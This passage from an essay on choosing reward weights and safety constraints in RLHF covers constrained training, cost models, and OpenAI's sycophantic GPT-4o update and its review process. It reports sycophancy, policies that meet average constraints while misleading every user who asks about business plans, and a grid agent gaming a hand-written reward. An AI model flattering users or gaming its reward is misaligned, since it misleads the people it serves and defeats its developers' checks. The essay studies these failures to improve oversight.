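A model can also meet a threshold on its training batches and miss it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test on held-out prompts, which computes a statistical bound on the model's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can fall back on the earlier one.

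For a 90% pass rate and 95% confidence, the test would work like this:

| Replies tested | Share that pass | Lower bound on the true pass rate | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 92% | 89.8% | No solution found |
| 400 | 93% | 90.9% | Model accepted |
| 1,000 | 92% | 90.6% | Model accepted |

A model that passed exactly 90% of the time would fail this test about 95% of the time. The team therefore makes the training limit stricter than the test limit by adding a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost.

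In experiments with three models of between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability. "Safe" means that a learned cost model gives the replies a low average cost on prompts like those in the test. The guarantee doesn't cover individual replies, and it would weaken if a developer kept retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a model passed.

### When the multiplier doesn't settle

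The alternating updates can cycle around the solution without reaching it. Suppose the algorithm trains the policy fully in every round and updates λ with a step size of 1, and λ starts at 1.45. The policy writes only A, no reply passes, and λ rises by 0.9 to 2.35. The policy then writes only B, every reply passes, and λ falls by 0.1 per round, returning to 1.45 after nine rounds.

Over each cycle of ten rounds, 90% of the replies are accurate, as the constraint requires. But a developer releases the model from one round, and that model either always flatters or never does. Real training changes the policy more gradually, so the swings are less extreme, but the problem remains. Moskovitz and colleagues saw multipliers and rewards swing widely in a run where both rewards had to stay at or below their thresholds, and warn that averaging can hide this. To steady the updates, they kept the multipliers'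 influence within fixed bounds.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) proposes a more thorough remedy. Each round begins with a trial step for both the policy and the multiplier. The algorithm then returns to the starting point and takes the real step, updating each against the trial value of the other. This damps the circling because each update accounts for how the other is likely to change.

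Li and colleagues prove that the final policy, not just the average, converges to the best one if the policy can take any form. For a real neural network, they prove that it gets close, with an error that depends on how well the algorithm estimates the rewards and on what the network can represent. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every threshold with room to spare. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to prove that a constrained problem is equivalent to finding the policy that does best against the least favourable multipliers.

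### Where an average allows failures

An average constraint lets the policy choose where to fail, and the policy earns most by failing where compliance is most expensive. Suppose business plans make up 10% of the training prompts, and everyday questions make up the rest. People like flattery about their business plans much more than they like a misleading answer to an everyday question:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Lead of the misleading reply in learned reward | Pass rate of the best policy |
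| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday question | 90% | 0.2 | 100% |
| Business plan | 10% | 1.5 | 0% |

The overall pass rate is 90%, so the policy meets the constraint while misleading every user who asks about a business plan. If business plans made up 20% of the prompts, the same constraint would let the policy mislead only half of those users. A developer can prevent such failures by setting a separate threshold, with its own multiplier, for each kind of prompt that matters, but this works only for the kinds the developer thinks to separate.

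The problem is worse when the constraint applies to a graded score, because very safe replies can then offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Two replies with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is harmful.

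Their method penalises only the part of each reply's cost that is above zero, so safe replies can't offset unsafe ones. A reply within the limit trains the model on helpfulness alone. The weight on the penalty rises as long as any reply breaks the limit, up to a cap, and never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that this weight isn't a true Lagrange multiplier. The standard theory is likely to fail for limits on every reply, because there may be no policy that meets them all with room to spare.

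They compared their method with Safe RLHF on two models. The cost columns use a learned cost model, and the last column gives GPT-4's judgments on a mostly different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Replies within the limit | Replies GPT-4 judged safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on each reply | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
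| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, limit on each reply | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama has an average cost far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its replies break the limit. The Llama rows are also the fairer comparison, because the team trained both Llama versions itself but used a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca that others had released. The stricter method slightly raised the average helpfulness score for both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. With the stricter method, between 4% and 9% of replies still broke a limit that was supposed to hold for every reply.

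### Is a threshold easier to defend than a weight?

A manager or regulator can understand "at least 90% of replies must pass the accuracy check" without knowing anything about reward models, and the requirement means the same thing after the developer retrains one. Constraints have this advantage over weights such as "w = 2" when the constrained quantity is something people can count and check.

The case for using a constraint is much weaker when the constrained quantity is a learned score. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model often gives harmless replies a positive cost, which marks them as harmful. One reply told a novelist to have a character call a locksmith instead of picking a lock, and the cost model scored it at 0.80. The team also tested 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model. Human experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe, but the cost model passed only 94.

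They blame the way the cost model learns. Five replies to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe reply below another can push the lower-ranked reply's score past zero, into the unsafe range. A limit of zero may therefore forbid many replies that nobody objects to. The wide gap in the last table between the cost model's safety ratings and GPT-4's suggests that the score may also be too lenient elsewhere, although the difference in prompts could explain some of the gap.

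A developer may also set a threshold that the model can't reach. If the model's most accurate policy passes only 85% of the time, a 90% constraint raises the multiplier in every round. The learned reward eventually counts for almost nothing, and the policy gives up any amount of tact for a tiny gain in accuracy. A cap on the multiplier prevents this, but the multiplier then ends the run at the cap, so whoever set the cap has chosen w. Moskovitz and colleagues encountered unreachable targets when they tried to find thresholds automatically during a single run. Their search sometimes proposed a very high METEOR score and a very low intent score. They had to start the search near the untrained model's scores and abandon any pair of thresholds after an eighth of the run.

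A hard limit can also misstate what people want. With a threshold of 90%, a policy that passes 89.9% of the time ranks below one that always passes, however much more people like its replies. If it passes 90% of the time, it can rank above the other. Bowling and colleagues note that constrained goals can lack the break-even points that ordinary preferences have. Such a jump makes sense for a legal limit, but few people would care that much about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

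The harder problem is that someone still has to justify the 90% threshold. With a threshold, the developer chooses the pass rate and training finds the weight, called the multiplier, whereas a developer who sets the weight directly leaves the pass rate to training. Developers who know what failure rate is tolerable should state that, and those who know how much preference reward they would give up for an accurate reply should state the weight. Reviewers need to see both the pass rate and the weight, whichever one the developer chose. Someone who would approve a 90% pass rate might object on learning that the multiplier settled at 6, or that nearly all the failures were replies about business plans.

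## Tuning the weights and deciding who answers for them

Developers usually choose a weight or a pass rate by trying several and keeping the one that scores best on a test. The value judgment then depends on what the test measures, so anyone reviewing the weights has to review the test too.

### How the selection metric sets the priority

Suppose a developer trains four models on the business-plan example, at w = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with no KL penalty. The best policies at 0 and 1 always write the flattering reply A, and the best policies at 2 and 3 always write the accurate reply B. The metric the developer uses to compare the models decides which pair looks better:

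| Metric | Models that flatter (w = 0 or 1) | Models that are accurate (w = 2 or 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people who would pick this reply over the other | 82% | 18% |
| Share of replies that pass the accuracy check | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two | 41% | 59% |

The accurate models win on the simple average, but they would lose if popularity made up more than 61% of the combined score. A developer who searches over w to avoid choosing it by hand still chooses how much popularity counts in that score.

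*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) makes this choice openly. It searches for the best mix of datasets to train a reward model on, and judges the result by helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because these metrics can conflict, the experimenters state a priority for each search, weighting one metric at 0.96 and each of the others at 0.01.

Fitting the weights to data also requires judgment. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) rates AI safety judges on three kinds of failure, and acknowledges that its default weights reflect a prior view of how serious each kind is. It proposes learning the weights from held-out decisions instead. One of its suggested targets counts unsafe behaviour that a judge passed and safe behaviour that it flagged, each multiplied by a penalty that somebody has to set.

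### Why ordinary benchmarks miss bad weights

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, ten of which are conflict cases like the business plan. Two models, trained at w = 1 and w = 2, each get 80% of the other 990 right. The w = 1 model fails all ten conflict cases and the w = 2 model passes them all, so their overall scores are 79.2% and 80.2%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the developer can't distinguish the models by these scores. On a test set of only conflict cases, they would score 0% and 100%.

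Adding conflict cases makes things worse if the metric is popularity. Suppose users compare the two models and have a preference only on conflict cases, which make up 10% of their prompts. About 53% of the votes would go to the model that flatters. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in that result.

*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, compared one fixed set of weights with weights that an AI judge wrote for each task. The three models tested scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety with the fixed weights, and usefulness differed by at most a point. The project kept the fixed weights because they were simpler and easier to reproduce. That is a sensible engineering decision, but similar averages don't show that the two approaches make the same trade-offs, since the models could be failing on different tasks. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a commentary on the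 system card for one of OpenAI's models, similarly objects to broad claims about alignment that rest on tests of mundane use.

### Experiments on trial-and-error reward design

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people tune rewards by hand. Of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function, much like the self-driving researchers.

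The test uses a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps, becomes thirsty at random, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so the designer has to decide how much relieving thirst is worth compared with relieving hunger.

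The team trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score the agents earned. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12; they would have been near 1 if the same functions had done well under both settings. Agents trained with one of the reward functions earned about 94,000 points over training with one setting and about 13,000 with another.

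Another test used 107 reward functions that people had written by hand, all of which described the task correctly in easy layouts. Correlations between the functions' rankings under four learning algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.25. A developer who tunes weights with one algorithm therefore has little reason to expect them to suit another.

Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, wrote those functions. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than the submitted one when used with at least one standard algorithm.

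The results also show that a designer who tests only easy layouts can miss a flaw in the reward function. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions had a best policy that solved the task. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant gave the agent 0.5 points for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. This did no harm when the corners were adjacent, but when they were opposite, the best policy was to stay hungry and keep collecting the 0.5 points.

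Booth and colleagues studied only one simple task, and they knew its true score. Chatbot developers don't have a true score, so their job is probably harder. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for the collision weight.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

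OpenAI initially judged that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o had weakened the reward signal that was limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Besides the new reward from users' ratings, the update included changes for memory and fresher data. OpenAI gave no weights, so outsiders can't calculate how far the balance between rewards moved. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

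Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began a full rollback the next day.

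*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI selected this version. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates and tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with users. Users preferred one candidate's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this candidate was too eager to validate people.

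The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss it. Either way, the A/B test couldn't have settled the question, because if people like flattery, more flattery will score as an improvement in a test of what they like.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

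OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- Approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and let problems such as deception or personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users test a model early.
- Give spot checks and hands-on testing more influence over the final decision.
- Improve the offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Evaluate more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave.
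- Announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The promises about measurement have the strongest public evidence of adoption. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, includes a sycophancy evaluation. The GPT-4o baseline scored 0.145, while two GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the model that scored 0.052 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) added evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance.

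OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward for GPT-5. This addresses the fault directly, but the company has to choose a weight for another term. If the offline evaluation resembles the reward, the offline improvement is less surprising and the results from real users are more informative.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 prompts that test adherence to 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are mostly simple and everyday and the scores don't account for importance. One prompt tests whether a bot that must answer in a single haiku refuses to write three. It counts as much towards the total as a prompt about honesty, and this equal weighting is itself a choice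 of weights.

Outsiders have a harder time judging whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over bad model behaviour. A published sycophancy score shows that the company measures sycophancy, but not that a bad score would outweigh good A/B test results.

### A sweep over conflict cases

A developer can find most of the trade-offs in a set of weights before the weights reach users. The procedure extends the indifference calculation from a few examples to a maintained test set:

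1. Collect conflict cases for every pair of rewards, and keep them out of both training and the search over weights. Include the kinds of prompt where a mistake would do most harm, even if they are rare.
2. Change one weight at a time, holding everything else fixed, and recalculate which reply has the higher total in each case.
3. Record the flip, meaning the weight at which the winner changes.
4. Train short runs at a few of these weights, and check whether the models behave as the totals predict.
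5. Ask someone other than the person tuning the weights to approve the winners, before anyone sees the benchmark scores.
6. Repeat the sweep after any change to the reward model, its data, the normalisation, the prompt mix, β or the list of rewards.
7. Publish the trade-offs in terms that people outside the company can understand.

Using cases from earlier sections, a small sweep over w might look like this:

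| Conflict case | Lead of the more popular reply in learned reward | Its shortfall on accuracy | More accurate reply wins if w is above | Reply the reviewer approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday question | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | The accurate one |
| Business plan | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | The accurate one |
| Terminal diagnosis | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | The gentle one |

Any w between 1.5 and 5 gives the approved winner in all three cases. If the reviewer also wanted accuracy to win in a case where it wins only when w is above 6, no single weight would work. The developer would then need a better accuracy check or a different rule for combining the rewards.

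The repeat in step 6 might have helped with GPT-4o. In the first section's example, adding a user-approval score moved the business-plan flip from 1.5 to 2.5. A new sweep would reveal such a shift within minutes, even though nobody had changed w.

Step 4 is necessary because the policy may not always choose the behaviour with the higher total. In the earlier KL example with β = 0.5, the best policy still flattered more than a third of users at w = 2, even though accuracy had the higher total. That rate may be unacceptable, so the reviewer should approve the rate of flattery as well as which behaviour scores higher.

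Reviewers should also read the replies themselves, because a table that records only "refused" or "complied" can miss compromises. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) prints a model's replies to the same prompt under different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. In one example, a user asks for sexually explicit content, and the model with equal weights declines but offers a milder romantic scene, which the paper describes as possibly still risky.

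The size of the test set limits what a clean result can prove. If a model gives the approved reply in all 300 cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of similar cases. The result gives little evidence about kinds of conflict missing from the set. OpenAI's testers, for example, would have needed cases about flattery to detect it, but the company had no release test for it.

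Step 5 separates tuning from approval because the person tuning the weights usually wants a higher score. The approver needs the authority to reject a model that scores well. The testers who doubted GPT-4o didn't have that authority. Chan suggests in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers name an employee who is responsible for whether a model follows its published specification. The same person could sign off on the flips.

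### Public priorities and private weights

OpenAI publishes its priorities in far more detail than its reward weights. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also updates the chain of command, the rules for which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them.

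Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values often conflict and that the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs. The main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so a reader or a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. A benchmark with few conflict cases has the same weakness.

For the business plan, though, the stated priority is fairly clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and work against the user's interests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October version keeps the rule against telling people what the model thinks they want to hear. Reply B should therefore rank above reply A. Nobody outside the company can tell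 how much learned reward OpenAI's training gives up to get this result.

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out exact training recipes because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is a good reason to keep weights out of the Spec, but the system cards don't give them either. The GPT-5 card discloses that a sycophancy score served as a reward but not how much it counted, and its training section covers data sources, filtering and reinforcement learning in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also begins its training section with the data.

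Research papers are often more open. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI published both their method for fitting safety weights and the hand-set values they compared it with. Ban and colleagues reported setting every weight to 1, and Tang and colleagues gave the β values for a trillion-parameter model. Developers can evidently publish such numbers, but the settings in a paper may differ from those used in a product.

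OpenAI is also clearer about who approves the Spec than about who approves a reward. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI has also collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide, adopting some of the resulting proposals and deferring or rejecting others. These people can influence the written priorities, but they can check whether training follows those priorities only by watching how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

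Regulation also applies first to the written priorities. Chan notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to submit their specifications to the EU's AI Office. Developers probably have to document whether models follow them only for behaviour related to systemic risks. Chan also warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to write vaguer specifications or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve.

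### Should anyone review the weights, or only the behaviour?

Reward weights affect a chatbot's users only through its replies. A weight of 2 can be strict or lenient depending on the units of the learned reward, the normalisation, the prompt mix and β. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, halving a weight barely changed the model, and Booth and colleagues found that the same reward function could work well or badly depending on the algorithm's settings. An ethics committee that approved "w = 2" without this information would know almost nothing about the behaviour it was approving. Disclosure can also have drawbacks. Chan points out that training details are commercially valuable and that attackers could exploit some of them.

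On the other side, tests only sample behaviour, and the GPT-4o update did well on its tests. Some failures are also hard for users to report because, as Chan notes, a person may not realise that a model has manipulated them. The weights apply to every training prompt, including kinds that no tester thought of, and reviewers can examine them before the developer pays for a training run. The weights also record a particular person's decision, which makes it easier to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

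Published reasons for weights can be too weak to pass such a review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends starting with 2.0 for safety, 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. This supports giving safety priority but doesn't explain why it should count twice as much as helpfulness. If safety were a pass-or-fail check and helpfulness kept its Bradley–Terry units, these weights would favour a harmful reply over a safe one whenever more than 88% of people found the harmful reply more helpful. Many readers who agree that harmful content is much worse would object to that result.

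The argument for reviewing only behaviour is right that a weight's value means little by itself. It should also prevail when deciding whether to release a model, since good weights can still produce a bad model. It is much less convincing as an argument against reviewing flips, which already take account of units and show which goal wins in a case that people can judge. Reviewers don't need to approve every adjustment. If a developer moves w from 2 to 2.2 and the same goal still wins in every conflict case, the change needs little discussion. But if the developer lowers w to 1 because a training run was unstable, flattery wins the business-plan case, and someone should have to defend that change.

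The organisations that deploy a model could also make part of the choice. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that when β is small, training on one set of weights makes the model worse for anyone who would choose different ones. A model trained at w = 1 writes the flattering reply, which is worth 2.0 to someone whose own weight is 2, while the accurate reply would be worth 2.5. The paper proposes leaving the weighting until deployment, when the deployer can select outputs using its own priorities. This would suit a hospital and a joke-writing app better than one compromise between them. The hospital would then have to justify its own weight, and it would need its own conflict cases, because the developer's set may not include any questions about diagnosis.
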